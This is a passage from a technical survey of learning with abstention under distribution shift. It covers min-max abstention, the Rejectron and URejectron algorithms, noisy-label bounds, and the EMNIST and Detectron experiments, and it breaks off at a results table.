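loss(f, a) = (1/n) · Σ [α·a_i + (1 − a_i)·(1 if h is wrong on x_i, otherwise 0)],

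where a_i is the probability of abstaining on the i-th test input x_i. All abstentions now count on the test inputs. Rejecting an input from P matters only if such inputs occur in the batch.

This distinguishes the two learners in the earlier example, where all classifiers are constant, because the learner that rejects everything outside the range of P now incurs a loss of α for each needless rejection.

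The learner cannot calculate its loss, because it does not know f. It does know that f is in the version space V, so it can choose the abstention probabilities that minimize the worst loss over all the remaining candidates:

minimize, over a_1, …, a_n between 0 and 1, the maximum of loss(g, a) over all g in V.

Kalai and Kanade call this *min-max abstention*. They stress that the learner knows everything that defines the optimization problem: the training labels, the test inputs, h and C. In a realizable problem, the minimized worst loss is also an upper bound on the true loss for the current batch, whatever P and Q are.

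### The interval example with a price

In the earlier example with ten training inputs, h answers 0 everywhere, and the only uncertain test inputs are the four copies of 8 and the single 20. The true interval cannot contain both 8 and 20. The learner answers the other five test inputs.

Suppose it abstains with probability a on each copy of 8 and with probability b on 20. Its worst loss is

[α·(4a + b) + max(4(1 − a), 1 − b)]/10.

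The first term is the price of abstaining. The second is the expected number of mistakes under the worse of the two possible intervals.

At α = 0.2, the best choice is a = b = 1. The learner then abstains on all five uncertain inputs, so its loss is 5 × 0.2/10 = 0.10 wherever the true interval lies.

At α = 0.6, the best choice is a = 0.75 and b = 0. The learner then makes one mistake on average whether the interval covers 8 or 20, and its worst loss is (0.6 × 3 + 1)/10 = 0.28. Abstaining more often on 8 alone would not lower the worst loss, because the learner would still make a mistake if the interval covered 20. It would have to abstain more on both points, and the extra abstentions would add 2α to the total loss for every expected mistake avoided, so this helps only when α is below 1/2.

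The table compares this rule with the selective classifiers that Rejectron produced for the same data.

| Rule | Worst loss at α = 0.2 | Worst loss at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reject 8 only (Rejectron, ε = 0.25) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Reject 8 and 20 (Rejectron, ε = 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Min-max abstention | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At α = 0.6, abstaining on three of the four copies of 8 and answering the fourth gives the same worst loss as the fractional answer, so the rule may treat identical inputs differently.

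A price above 1/2 is also unusual, since a coin flip is wrong only half the time. The rule abstains at α = 0.6 because it cannot change h's labels. If it could answer 1 on each copy of 8 with probability 3/8, and 0 elsewhere, its worst expected loss would be 0.25 without abstaining.

### How to compute the rule

For a fixed candidate g, the loss is a linear function of the abstention probabilities. The worst loss is the maximum of these functions over all g in V, so it is convex and standard methods can minimize it. Kalai and Kanade use the ellipsoid algorithm, which repeatedly shrinks a region that contains the best solution, though they note that simpler methods would also work. Each step requires finding the g in V with the greatest loss for the current probabilities.

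An ERM oracle can find this g by the same method Rejectron uses to find a rival. The learner gives the oracle 4n² copies of each training input with h's label, and about 3n(1 − a_i) copies of each test input x_i with the opposite of h's label. The training copies carry enough weight that the oracle returns a classifier in V that disagrees with h mainly where the learner is likely to answer. These disagreements show where further abstention would reduce the loss.

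The result has a worst-case loss within 1/n of the minimum possible, after a number of steps polynomial in n. For n = 10,000, there would be four trillion copies of the training inputs alone, so in practice the oracle would have to accept weighted examples, of which 2n are enough.

Rejectron needs at most 1/ε + 1 ERM calls, which is usually far fewer than the other method needs. Both methods leave h unchanged, so an operator can add either to an existing classifier. If the price of abstaining changes, only the abstention probabilities need recalculating. Choosing h and the abstentions together would improve the classification bound by only a constant factor.

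### What the min-max rule guarantees

The proofs are short because the worst-case loss of the min-max rule is at most that of any other way of abstaining, including ways that use information the learner lacks.

Consider first the white-box adversary, who replaces some of the honest test inputs. A learner that knew which ones had been replaced could abstain on exactly those and pay α for each. The others are random draws from P, on which h and every other candidate in V nearly agree. The min-max rule does at least as well as this better-informed learner, up to the 1/n lost in the computation. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible set of replacements,

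loss ≤ α·(share of inputs replaced) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

In the earlier example, with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the adversary replaces 300,000 of a million test inputs. If each abstention counts as α = 0.1 of an error, abstaining on all the replacements would count as 30,000 errors. The min-max rule's total loss is equivalent to at most 30,423 errors.

When the test inputs come from a distribution Q instead, the comparison is with a learner that knows P and Q. It could turn the test inputs into draws from P by changing a share TV(P, Q) of them on average, and abstain on the ones it changed. Hence, on average over the random samples,

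expected loss ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

If P = Q, the first term is 0, leaving the ordinary d/n rate. For d = 10, the second term is 0.030 with 10,000 examples and 0.0004 with a million. The same bound holds for fresh inputs from Q if the learner substitutes each one into an existing batch, as described earlier.

The total variation distance can greatly overstate the need to abstain, as the mushroom example showed. Kalai and Kanade therefore give a stronger bound that uses D_k, the total excess of Q(x) over k·P(x):

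expected loss ≤ α·D_k + k·2d·log₂(3n)/n, for every k ≥ 1.

The comparison is with a learner that abstains on an input x with probability 1 − k·P(x)/Q(x) whenever this is positive. It abstains on a fraction D_k of inputs from Q. It answers each input at most k times as often as that input occurs under P, so its errors grow by at most a factor of k. In the mushroom example, TV(P, Q) is 0.91 and D_10 is 0.1. With α = 0.1, d = 10 and a million examples, the first bound is 0.091 and the bound at k = 10 is 0.014.

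If Q(x) is never more than k·P(x), then D_k is 0 and α disappears from the bound. This recovers the older theory's result for bounded density ratios. The learner does not need to know k or whether the density ratio is bounded, because k appears only in the analysis.

The bounds for a distribution Q are on the average loss. A bound that holds with high probability has to be larger by order α/√n, because the test sample varies by chance. Kalai and Kanade show this with their earlier two-input example, in which half of Q consists of copies of the input 2, whose label the learner cannot know. If α is below 1/2, then however the learner treats these copies, some label gives an average loss of at least α per copy. With 10,000 test inputs, about one sample in 44 contains 5,100 or more copies of 2 instead of the expected 5,000. At α = 0.2, the loss can then reach 0.102, while α·TV(P, Q) is 0.100.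 The adversarial bound doesn't require this extra term, because it is based on the number of inputs actually replaced.

### Linear regression

Kalai and Kanade also apply the rule to linear regression, where the learner predicts a number. For example, it might predict a patient's chance of success with a medical treatment when the training data include nobody at high risk from the treatment. Labels may be noisy, but the average label for an input x is w·x, where x and the unknown vector w each have length at most 1. The loss for an answer is the squared difference between the prediction and w·x, and the loss for abstaining is again α.

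The expected loss is at most α·TV(P, Q) + κ·log n/√n, where κ is a constant. The second term shrinks more slowly than in realizable classification, but it does not grow with the number of dimensions.

Because the labels are noisy, there may not be a linear function that fits them exactly. The learner therefore considers every linear function whose predictions on the training inputs are close to those of h in average squared difference, and must find the one that differs most from h on the test inputs. Reversing labels no longer works, since a number has no opposite label, and maximizing a squared difference is intractable in general. For linear functions, however, this is the Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem of optimizing a quadratic function subject to two quadratic constraints. It can be solved in polynomial time, so this version is efficient without assuming an ERM oracle.

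### Converting one guarantee into the other

A PQ guarantee implies a bound in the priced model. The loss on Q is α·rej_Q + err_Q, and rej_Q is at most rej_P + TV(P, Q), so

loss on Q ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + α·rej_P + err_Q.

Rejectron's theorem bounds the last two terms only to order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the min-max rule achieves d/n. The conversion therefore loses the faster rate that is possible when abstentions count toward the loss.

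In the other direction, Kalai and Kanade obtain a PQ guarantee with the right rate by mixing samples. The learner sets aside half of the labelled examples for training. It then builds a test batch in which each input comes from Q with a small probability λ and otherwise from P, using unused training inputs without their labels. It sets the price so that (1 − λ)·α = λ. Call the mixed distribution Q′. Counting only the rejections of inputs from P and the errors on inputs from Q gives

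loss on Q′ ≥ (1 − λ)·α·rej_P + λ·err_Q = λ·(rej_P + err_Q).

Since Q′ is mostly P, TV(P, Q′) is at most λ, and the expected loss on Q′ is at most α·λ + γ, where γ stands for the d/n term. Dividing by λ gives

expected value of (rej_P + err_Q) ≤ α + γ/λ.

Kalai and Kanade set λ = √(d/n), which makes both terms of order √(d/n) up to logarithms. Those logarithms matter in practice. For d = 10 and a million examples, λ is about 0.003 and the bound is 0.26. Setting λ = √γ, or about 0.029, lowers the bound to 0.058. Rejectron's theorem gives a bound of about 0.10 for the same numbers, but that bound holds with 95% probability rather than only on average.

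### When to use each formulation

With γ again standing for the d/n term, the priced bound limits the expected error rate on Q to α·TV(P, Q) + γ and the expected abstention rate on Q to TV(P, Q) + γ/α. When P = Q, a moderate price such as α = 0.1 keeps both at order d/n. When P and Q barely overlap, the error limit is close to α, so keeping errors low requires a low price, which raises γ/α. With d = 10 and a million examples, a price of 0.02 allows an error rate of about 2% and an abstention rate about 2 percentage points above the total variation distance. Keeping both the error rate and the extra abstentions small brings back a rate of order √(d/n).

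The priced model is the better choice when abstentions have a known cost and the operator cares about the total cost. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist can estimate the cost of each reading, and it pays for every scan sent, whether or not the scan came from P. The priced model is also better when P and Q are probably similar, because the user then gets the ordinary d/n guarantee without having to know that P and Q are similar.

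PQ-learning suits cases where some errors are too serious to trade against the cost of abstaining. If the test inputs are entirely unfamiliar and α = 0.1, the guarantee for priced abstention permits an error rate of about 10%, however much data there is. Rejectron's error bound falls towards 0 as the amount of data grows, though the classifier may answer on very few inputs.

The PQ guarantee also protects familiar inputs when they are a small minority of the test data. Suppose only 1% of a platform's messages are ordinary ones that resemble the training data, and the rest are spam. Abstaining on all the ordinary messages would add only 0.01·α to the average loss, so the priced guarantee gives their senders little protection. The PQ guarantee limits the rejection rate for ordinary messages to the same small value however much spam arrives. An operator who prefers the priced model can reduce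 this problem by adding unlabelled inputs from P to the test batch, as in the conversion above, so that abstaining on ordinary messages adds more to the average loss.

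## Noisy labels and imperfect model classes

The guarantees so far assume that every training label is correct and that some classifier f in C reproduces all of them. Real data often contain wrong labels, and the true rule may not belong to any class the learner can search. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse both cases. The learner can correct randomly flipped labels with enough extra data, but if C contains no perfect classifier, no amount of data brings both errors and rejections down to zero.

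### How one wrong label excludes the true function

Rejectron's error bound depends on the algorithm being able to select f, which requires f to agree with h on every training input. If one training label is wrong and h fits it, f disagrees with h on that input. With Λ = n + 1, this single disagreement makes the score of f negative, so Rejectron never selects f.

For the single-point class, whose functions are 1 at one point or nowhere, one wrong label can make Rejectron fail completely. Suppose f is 1 at x, and x occurs once among 100 training inputs, with the wrong label 0. All the training labels are then 0, and ERM may return the all-zero function as h. If Q always returns x, h is wrong on every test input. The only classifier that disagrees with h on x is f, and its score is 1 − 101/100 = −0.01, so Rejectron stops at once, accepts x and has an error rate of 1 on Q. Because h fits the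 training data perfectly, the learner has no sign that a label is wrong.

The bound on rejections survives, because with Λ = n + 1 Rejectron never rejects a training input, whatever the labels are.

### Labels flipped at random

In the Massart noise model, the label of an input x is wrong with probability η(x), independently for each example. An adversary may choose these probabilities, but none may exceed a fixed η below 1/2. The true rule f is still in C, and Goldwasser and colleagues still count errors on Q against f.

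Since the correct label is always the more likely one, a classifier's error on noisy labels indicates how often it differs from f. Where a classifier g agrees with f, it contradicts the noisy label with probability η(x). Where it disagrees with f, it does so with probability 1 − η(x), which is higher by 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over P gives

(1 − 2η) · (error of g against f) ≤ (error of g on noisy labels) − (error of f on noisy labels).

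For example, if every label is wrong with probability 0.2, f has a noisy error of 20%. A classifier that differs from f on 1% of inputs has a noisy error of 20.6%. A large enough sample can detect this difference.

The learner uses this in three steps:

1. Draw N extra labelled examples and run ERM on them to get a classifier ĥ.
2. Replace the labels of the original n training inputs with those that ĥ gives them.
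3. Run Rejectron on the relabelled sample.

Because a single wrong label can exclude f, ĥ must label all n inputs correctly. If ĥ differs from f with probability at most δ/(2n), the chance of any mistake among the n inputs is at most δ/2. By the inequality above, it is enough for the noisy error of ĥ to be within δ(1 − 2η)/(2n) of the best possible. The general sample bound for agnostic learning grows with the inverse square of this gap, so N is of order

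d·n²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The final guarantee is almost the same as for clean labels. The only change in the formula for ε* is that ln(16/δ) becomes ln(32/δ).

This shows that PQ-learning is possible under Massart noise with a polynomial number of examples, but the number is far too large to be practical. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, a training sample of 10,000 requires about a trillion extra examples, even if the hidden constant is only 1. At that sample size, the theorem still allows a 57% error rate on Q. A training sample of a million requires about 10^16 extra examples. Raising η to 0.45 multiplies the number of extra examples by 36.

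The formula is probably pessimistic, since ERM can learn faster under Massart noise than the general agnostic bound suggests. If the noise comes from annotators who make independent mistakes, the operator can also clean the labels by asking several annotators about each training input and taking a majority vote, which requires far fewer labels. At η = 0.2, about 70 votes per input are enough to make all 10,000 labels correct with 95% probability, for a total of 700,000 labels instead of a trillion. Voting doesn't help if the annotators share a misconception, but Massart noise excludes that case too, because it requires the correct label to be the more likely one for every input.

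### When no classifier in C is perfect

The second model allows systematic mistakes. In this model, some f in C has an error rate of at most η on the training data and at most η̃ on the test data, both measured against the actual labels. The learner must know η, which ordinary agnostic learning doesn't require, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this setting "semi-agnostic".

When the training and test data come from the same distribution, an imperfect class does little harm. With η = 0.02 and enough data, ERM returns a classifier with an error rate close to 2% and has no need to abstain. One might hope for errors and rejections of about 2% when the distributions differ, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is impossible. For a certain class of VC dimension 1, every learner faces some problem on which

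expected value of (rej_P + err_Q) ≥ max(√(η/8), η̃).

The proof of the first term uses the single-point functions again. For η = 0.02, ten rare inputs each have probability 0.01 under P, and an eleventh input has the remaining 0.90. Every training label is 0. The function f is 1 at one of the ten rare inputs, chosen at random, so it is wrong on 1% of the training data, within the permitted 2%. Q is uniform over the ten rare inputs, and the test labels match f exactly, so η̃ = 0.

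The training data and the unlabelled test inputs contain no information about which rare input f labels 1. If the learner rejects all ten, it rejects 0.10 of P. If it answers 0 on all ten, it is wrong on one of them, which is 0.10 of Q, and if it answers 1 on all ten, it is wrong on 0.90 of Q. Mixing these strategies doesn't help. Rejecting one rare input adds 0.01 to the rejection rate, while answering 0 on it adds 0.01 to the expected error rate, since it is the positive one with probability 1/10 and makes up 1/10 of Q. The rejection rate on P plus the expected error rate on Q is therefore at least 0.10 for every learner.

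In general, the construction uses about √(2/η) rare inputs, each with probability η/2 under P. Rejecting them all or answering 0 on them all gives a total of about √(η/2). Rounding the number of inputs down to a whole number weakens the general bound to √(η/8), which is 0.05 for η = 0.02. The construction uses only half of the training error that f is allowed. Using all of it, with seven rare inputs of probability 0.02 each, would raise the unavoidable total from 0.10 to 0.14.

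The earlier lower bound for realizable problems shrank as the training sample grew, because the difficulty came from inputs the learner had not seen. Here, a learner with a million training examples sees each rare input about 10,000 times, always with the label 0. Under Massart noise, that would make it almost certain that 0 is the correct label. In the semi-agnostic model, one of these inputs may have the wrong label every time it appears in training.

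The second term, η̃, reflects mistakes that f makes on the test data. Suppose P and Q both always return the same input. Its training label is always 0, but its test label is 1 with probability η̃, which is at most 1/2. Answering 0 gives an error rate of η̃, answering 1 does no better, and rejecting the input means rejecting all of P. The published proof allows any training distribution, but P must include this input, since the learner could otherwise reject it without rejecting any of P.

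A learner can keep either of the two rates low, but only by letting the other rise. As before, λ is the smallest sum of training and test error of any classifier in C, and ρ is the permitted rejection rate on P. Klivans and colleagues point out that a modified version of the same construction rules out an error rate below order λ/ρ, even with unlimited data and computing time. In the example with ten rare inputs, λ is 0.01. A learner with ρ = 0.05 can reject only five of them, and the positive one is among the other five half the time, so the expected error rate is at least 0.05. With ρ = 0.01, a problem with two rare inputs forces an expected error rate of 0.25.

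### Lowering the weight Λ

Rejectron can handle an imperfect model class if Λ is much smaller than n + 1. Because of how it scores rival classifiers, it rejects a region only when the region is more than Λ times as common among the test inputs as among the training inputs. This resembles the rule behind the ideal acceptance set S*, with Λ in place of 1/ε. Raising Λ gives the training labels more weight and makes Rejectron slower to reject.

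In the single-point example with one wrong label among 100, setting Λ = 10 raises the score of f from −0.01 to 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. Rejectron then selects f and rejects x. It loses one training input in 100 and makes no errors on Q.

To bound the rejections, consider the classifier c that Rejectron selects in a given round. Its score is at least 0, because h is always available with a score of 0. Hence

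Λ · (share of training inputs that the round rejects) ≤ (share of test inputs that the round rejects).

Rejectron can remove each test input only once, so the right-hand sides add up to at most 1 over all rounds. Rejectron therefore rejects at most a fraction 1/Λ of the training inputs. This holds for any labels, including adversarial ones. If Rejectron rejects a tenth of the test sample, the same argument gives the stronger bound 1/(10Λ).

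The bound on errors starts from the fact that h makes no more training mistakes than f. If f contradicts a share e of the training labels, h contradicts at most the same share, so the two disagree on at most 2e of the training inputs. When Rejectron stops, the score of f is at most ε. It follows that h and f disagree on at most ε + 2Λe of the test sample among accepted inputs. Adding the share ẽ of test labels that f gets wrong gives

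error rate on the test sample ≤ ε + 2Λe + ẽ.

This also gives some protection against an attacker who falsifies training labels, a case the realizable theorem does not cover. Suppose f is correct on every test input and the attacker changes 10 of 10,000 training labels. With Λ = 20, the changes add at most 2 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, to the bound on the error rate, whichever labels the attacker changes. Rejectron rejects at most 5% of the training inputs.

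### The guarantee for future inputs

To extend these bounds to fresh inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε* = 4·√((d·ln(2n) + ln(48/δ))/n) and Λ = 1/√(8η + ε*²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then satisfies

err_Q ≤ 2√(2η) + 2η̃ + 4ε* and rej_P ≤ 4√(2η) + 4ε*.

As n grows, ε* shrinks to 0 but the terms with η and η̃ remain. For η = 0.02 and η̃ = 0, the upper bounds approach 0.4 for the error rate and 0.8 for the rejection rate, and Λ approaches 2.5. The lower bound on the sum of the two rates is only 0.05. The upper and lower bounds all grow as √η, but their constants differ greatly.

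Much of this gap comes from the proof, which doubles several quantities when it moves from samples to distributions. This doubling is unnecessary when the samples are large and the tolerance is fixed. The two sample bounds then hold almost unchanged for the distributions, so the error rate is at most about 2Λη + η̃ + ε and the rejection rate is at most about 1/Λ. With Λ = 5 and η = 0.02, each bound is about 0.2, ignoring ε. Their sum of 0.4 is less than three times the unavoidable 0.14 in the example with seven rare inputs.

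On a particular problem, Rejectron can also do far better than its guarantee. In the example with ten rare inputs, let h be the all-zero function. With Λ = 2.5, a rival that is 1 at a single rare input scores about 0.1 − 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.075. If the tolerance is lower than that, Rejectron rejects all ten inputs, which make up 10% of P, and makes no errors. With Λ above 10, every such rival scores below zero, so Rejectron accepts all ten and makes errors on 10% of Q. Both results achieve the best possible total for this problem.

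The training error of f matters much more than its test error. With η = 0 and η̃ = 0.02, the large-sample bounds are 4% for errors and 0 for rejections. Swapping the two values raises the bounds to 40% and 80%, because Q can concentrate on the few training inputs that f gets wrong. In the lower bound, for example, an input with probability 0.01 under P has probability 0.10 under Q. Test errors can't be magnified like this because they are already measured under Q.

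A smaller Λ also reduces the number of examples needed to remove Massart noise, because the relabelled sample no longer has to be perfect. Suppose ĥ differs from f on 0.01% of inputs from P. The relabelled data then form a semi-agnostic problem with η = 0.0001 and η̃ = 0, for which the large-sample guarantees are about 3% for errors and 6% for rejections. With d = 10 and a label noise rate of 0.2, training ĥ would take about three billion examples under the general agnostic bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. That number is still large, but it no longer grows with n².

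### Why the learner must know η

η describes a classifier that does well on both the training data and the test data, so a user can't estimate it from held-out training data, as they could estimate the best classifier's error in ordinary agnostic learning. In the example with ten rare inputs, the all-zero function fits the training data perfectly. A user who concluded that η is 0 would choose a very high Λ and accept every input. The classifier that is correct on the test data has a training error of 1%, but a user could learn this only from labelled test inputs.

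Overestimating η is safer than underestimating it, because the guarantee then holds for the higher value, though with more rejections. If the user assumes η = 0.001 when the true value is 0.02, Λ is about 11 and the bound on errors exceeds 1, so it gives no protection. The bound on rejections depends only on Λ, so it is still valid, at about 0.18 for large samples. Measuring the rejection rate on P would therefore not reveal the mistake.

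Rejectron can run without knowing η if the user chooses Λ from a rejection budget. For large samples, Λ = 2/ρ keeps the rejection rate on P within about ρ, and the bound on errors becomes 16η/ρ + 2η̃. The guarantee holds, but the user doesn't know its value. Knowing η lets the user balance the rejection and error rates. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* makes the same point about λ in its bound of order λ/ρ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later sharpened that bound with another polynomial-based method, covered in a later section.

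### Why training and test labels must be linked

The semi-agnostic model requires a single classifier to do well on both the training and test data. Without a link like this, the training labels would not help predict the test labels, as in the earlier example where every label is reversed at test time. Changing even some of the labels causes errors that the learner can't detect.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proved a similar limit for TDS learning, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test distribution. The learner must accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. No such learner can guarantee an error rate below order λ.

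For example, suppose P = Q and every training label is 0. At test time, either all the labels remain 0, or those in a region with probability 0.04 change to 1. C contains the all-zero function and the function that is 1 exactly on that region. The learner gets the same data in both cases. In the first case λ is 0, so the learner has to answer 0 almost everywhere. In the second case λ is 0.04, and the same answers are wrong on about 4% of test inputs. A PQ-learner could avoid these errors by rejecting the region, but it would then also reject 4% of P in the first case, where every answer would have been correct.

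### How accurate the best classifier has to be

The table gives the lower bound and the large-sample guarantees for several values of η, with η̃ = 0.

| η | Lower bound on rej_P + err_Q | Guarantee for err_Q | Guarantee for rej_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0035 | 0.028 | 0.057 |

At η = 1/32, or about 3%, the guarantee allows an error rate of 0.5 and a rejection rate of 1, while a coin flip has the same error rate on average and rejects nothing. To guarantee at most 5% errors and 10% rejections, f must agree with all but about 3 in 10,000 training labels, even with unlimited data. Finite samples make the requirement stricter because the term 4ε* is added to each bound. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, this term is about 0.2. It remains even when the labels are perfect, and it is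 three to six times as large as the bounds from the realizable theorem.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ-learning may be especially difficult where machine learning can't achieve a low error rate. The lower bound supports this for any algorithm, since the unavoidable loss grows with √η in the worst case. The method therefore suits tasks with clear labels and very accurate classifiers better than tasks such as difficult medical diagnoses, where experts often disagree about the correct label. If experts disagree on 5% of training scans, even the best classifier may contradict a few per cent of the labels, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing about scans from a different hospital.

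## Rejecting without labels: URejectron and the experiments

Rejectron uses the training labels both to train h and to rule out competing classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed URejectron, an unsupervised version that chooses the acceptance set S from unlabelled inputs alone. They tested a simplified form of URejectron on handwritten letters in 2020. In 2022, Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron, their method based on Rejectron's search for disagreeing classifiers, on photographs and medical data.

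### Comparing pairs of classifiers

Rejectron compares h with one rival at a time. URejectron compares two candidates from C, c and c′, and neither has to fit the training labels. In each round it finds the pair with the highest score, where

score(c, c′) = (share of test inputs that lie in S and on which c and c′ disagree) − Λ · (share of training inputs on which c and c′ disagree).

Like Rejectron, URejectron stops searching when the highest score is at most ε. Otherwise it removes from S every input on which the two classifiers disagree. The weight Λ = n + 1 again ensures that it never rejects a training input.

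URejectron limits the errors because h and the true rule f are one of the possible pairs. In a realizable problem, both label every training input correctly, so they agree on all of them. Their score is therefore the share of test inputs that S accepts and h mislabels. URejectron cannot stop while this share exceeds ε, even though it does not need to know h or f.

The bound on rejections again comes from counting the possible acceptance sets. On 2n points, two classifiers from C can produce at most about (2n)^(2d) different patterns of disagreement. There are fewer than 1/ε rounds, so there are at most (2n)^(2d/ε) acceptance sets. The proof for Rejectron has the same bound because it rounds T + 1 up to 2/ε.

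URejectron therefore has the same guarantee as Rejectron in the transductive setting, where an adversary picks the test inputs, with the same tolerance ε* and the same limits on errors and on rejections of honest inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse URejectron only in this setting and give no matching theorem for fresh inputs from Q.

### What ignoring the labels makes possible

An operator can train h first and add S later without access to the training labels. The error bound holds for any h in C that makes no mistakes on the training data.

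The guarantee also holds for every f in C at once. A hospital that trains classifiers for several diseases on the same scans could use one acceptance set for all of them, as long as each true rule belongs to C. Rejectron would need a separate search for each disease, because its rivals must agree with that disease's classifier.

URejectron can also be used with a classifier that has more than two classes, since it doesn't need an "opposite" label. The theorem covers only two labels, but its argument extends to more if, whatever the true rule is, some pair of classifiers in C agrees on the training inputs and disagrees wherever h is wrong.

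Ignoring the labels does not protect the learner from wrong ones, however. In the earlier example with one wrong label among 100, h is wrong at the training input x. URejectron never rejects training inputs, so it accepts x, and the error rate on Q is 1, as it was for Rejectron.

### The stronger oracle

Rejectron can use an ordinary ERM oracle because it only has to reverse h's labels on the test inputs. URejectron has no fixed classifier whose labels it can reverse. It assigns the label 0 to Λ copies of each training input and the label 1 to each test input in S. It then has to find the *disagreement function* that makes the fewest mistakes on these data. A disagreement function outputs 1 where two classifiers in C differ and 0 where they agree.

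This requires an ERM oracle for the class of all such disagreement functions, which is richer than C. For example, two intervals can differ on two separate stretches of the line, so the oracle has to place two stretches instead of one. URejectron makes the same number of oracle calls per round as Rejectron and has the same limit on the number of rounds, but each call can be harder to carry out.

URejectron can be seen as separating test inputs from training inputs with regions of the right shape, such as the pair of wedges in the earlier four-point example. No single halfspace could produce that pair.

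### The cost in unnecessary rejections

The earlier interval example shows a possible disadvantage of ignoring the labels. The training inputs are again the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from 11 to 15, the test inputs are 2, 3, 4, 12, 14, 20 and four copies of 8, and the tolerance is 0.25. This time the true interval is [3, 13], so the training inputs 3, 4, 5, 11, 12 and 13 have the label 1, and the others have the label 0.

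These labels determine the label of every test input. The number 8 lies between the positive inputs 5 and 11, so it must be positive. An interval that contained both 13 and 20 would also contain 14, which is negative, so 20 must be negative. All the intervals that fit the training data give the same labels to the ten test inputs, so Rejectron finds no rival, rejects nothing and makes no errors.

URejectron can choose the pair [7, 9] and [19, 21]. Neither interval fits the training labels, but the two agree on every training input because neither covers any. They disagree on the four copies of 8 and on 20, so their score is 5/10 = 0.5. URejectron rejects these five inputs, half of the test sample, in the first round, and it would do so whatever the training labels were.

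The guarantee allows this because it limits rejections of inputs from P, and none of the ten training inputs is near 8 or 20. If the labels rarely determine the class of inputs that look new, the two algorithms reject much the same inputs. But if the classes form large, simple regions with gaps in the training data, URejectron may reject many inputs that h labels correctly.

### The letter-recognition experiment of 2020

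Goldwasser and colleagues described their experiments as a proof of concept. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and chose the eight lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t because each had more than 10,000 images. They put 7,000 images of each letter in the training set, 56,000 in all, and held back 3,000 of each.

They built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set consisted of the 24,000 ordinary letters they had kept back. The other half differed:

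- In the adversarial set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.
- In the natural set, the other half consisted of capital versions of the same eight letters.

The classifier h was either a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), which misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters, or a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3%. At that rate, the forest would misclassify about 108 of 3,000 images, so the attacker easily found a misclassified image.

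The method was a one-round version of URejectron that replaced the pairs of classifiers and the weight Λ with a second model. This model learned to tell training images from test images, and scored each image by how much it resembled the training data. The selective classifier rejected images whose score fell below a threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues plotted the results for many thresholds and found that some gave both few rejections on P and few errors among accepted test images.

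They compared this with SelectiveNet, a neural network that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed in 2019 to learn when to abstain from the training data alone. Its error rate was 0.81% in the test with capitals and 76.78% in the adversarial test. The second figure probably covers only the near-copies. It cannot be an average over all 48,000 images, because half of them were ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet hardly ever erred. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of images in the adversarial test, barely more than the 21% it rejected among ordinary letters, so it treated the near-copies much like ordinary letters.

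### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment confirms that an attacker can defeat a per-input method by repeating inputs that the method gets wrong, and that a method with access to the test set can detect the repetition. Both tests were easy for a method that sees the whole test set. All 24,000 near-copies came from eight images, so a simple search for duplicates would have found them. The capitals, as a group, also look different from the training letters. In either test, rejecting the entire added half would have left only ordinary letters, on which h was already accurate.

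The results provide little evidence about the algorithm in the theorem. A random forest or a neural network can separate many regions that a single halfspace cannot, so one round may be enough in practice. But the theorem does not support this, because such models are too rich. With 48,000 examples in each sample, ε* is below 1 only if the VC dimension is below about 1,450. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, which is often in the millions.

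Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because a user can't see the error curve without test labels. Rejectron's stopping rule is meant to solve this problem, but the experiment did not use it.

One of the three published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues made similar criticisms. The reviewer considered the tested method a baseline, "the naive thing to do" when the test inputs are available, and asked for a comparison with the full algorithm. The reviewer also proposed a harder attack, made by blending pairs of misclassified images. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that an evaluation on toy data should not take much effort, and kept the score at 5. The other two reviewers were positive, mainly because of the theory.

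The same reviewer doubted that natural shifts often fit the model. A developer would have to know that the training data are unrepresentative, be able to collect test inputs, and yet not label them. This objection is strong for the face classifiers discussed earlier, but weaker for private messages, which the developer may not be allowed to label.

### A test for harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues observed that researchers had hardly tried the ideas behind PQ-learning on real data. Their Detectron method applies these ideas to real data to test whether an existing classifier can be trusted on a new population at all, which is a simpler question than which inputs to reject.

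Detectron works in rounds, as Rejectron does, but on a small set of test inputs, often only 10 to 50. In each round, it trains a new classifier to disagree with the existing one on the remaining inputs, then removes the inputs on which the two disagree. It trains at most five new classifiers. The result is the share of test inputs on which at least one of them disagreed with the existing classifier.

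That share means little by itself, because a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost any small set, including one drawn from P. Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 random sets of the same size from P and raises an alarm if the share for the test set is higher than in 95% of these runs. When nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. A second version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifiers' average prediction is spread over the possible labels.

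The experiments covered three kinds of shift. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of small photographs made to imitate CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and the third data set contains heart-disease records from different health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random test sets, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%.

| Data | Test inputs | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best of the other methods |
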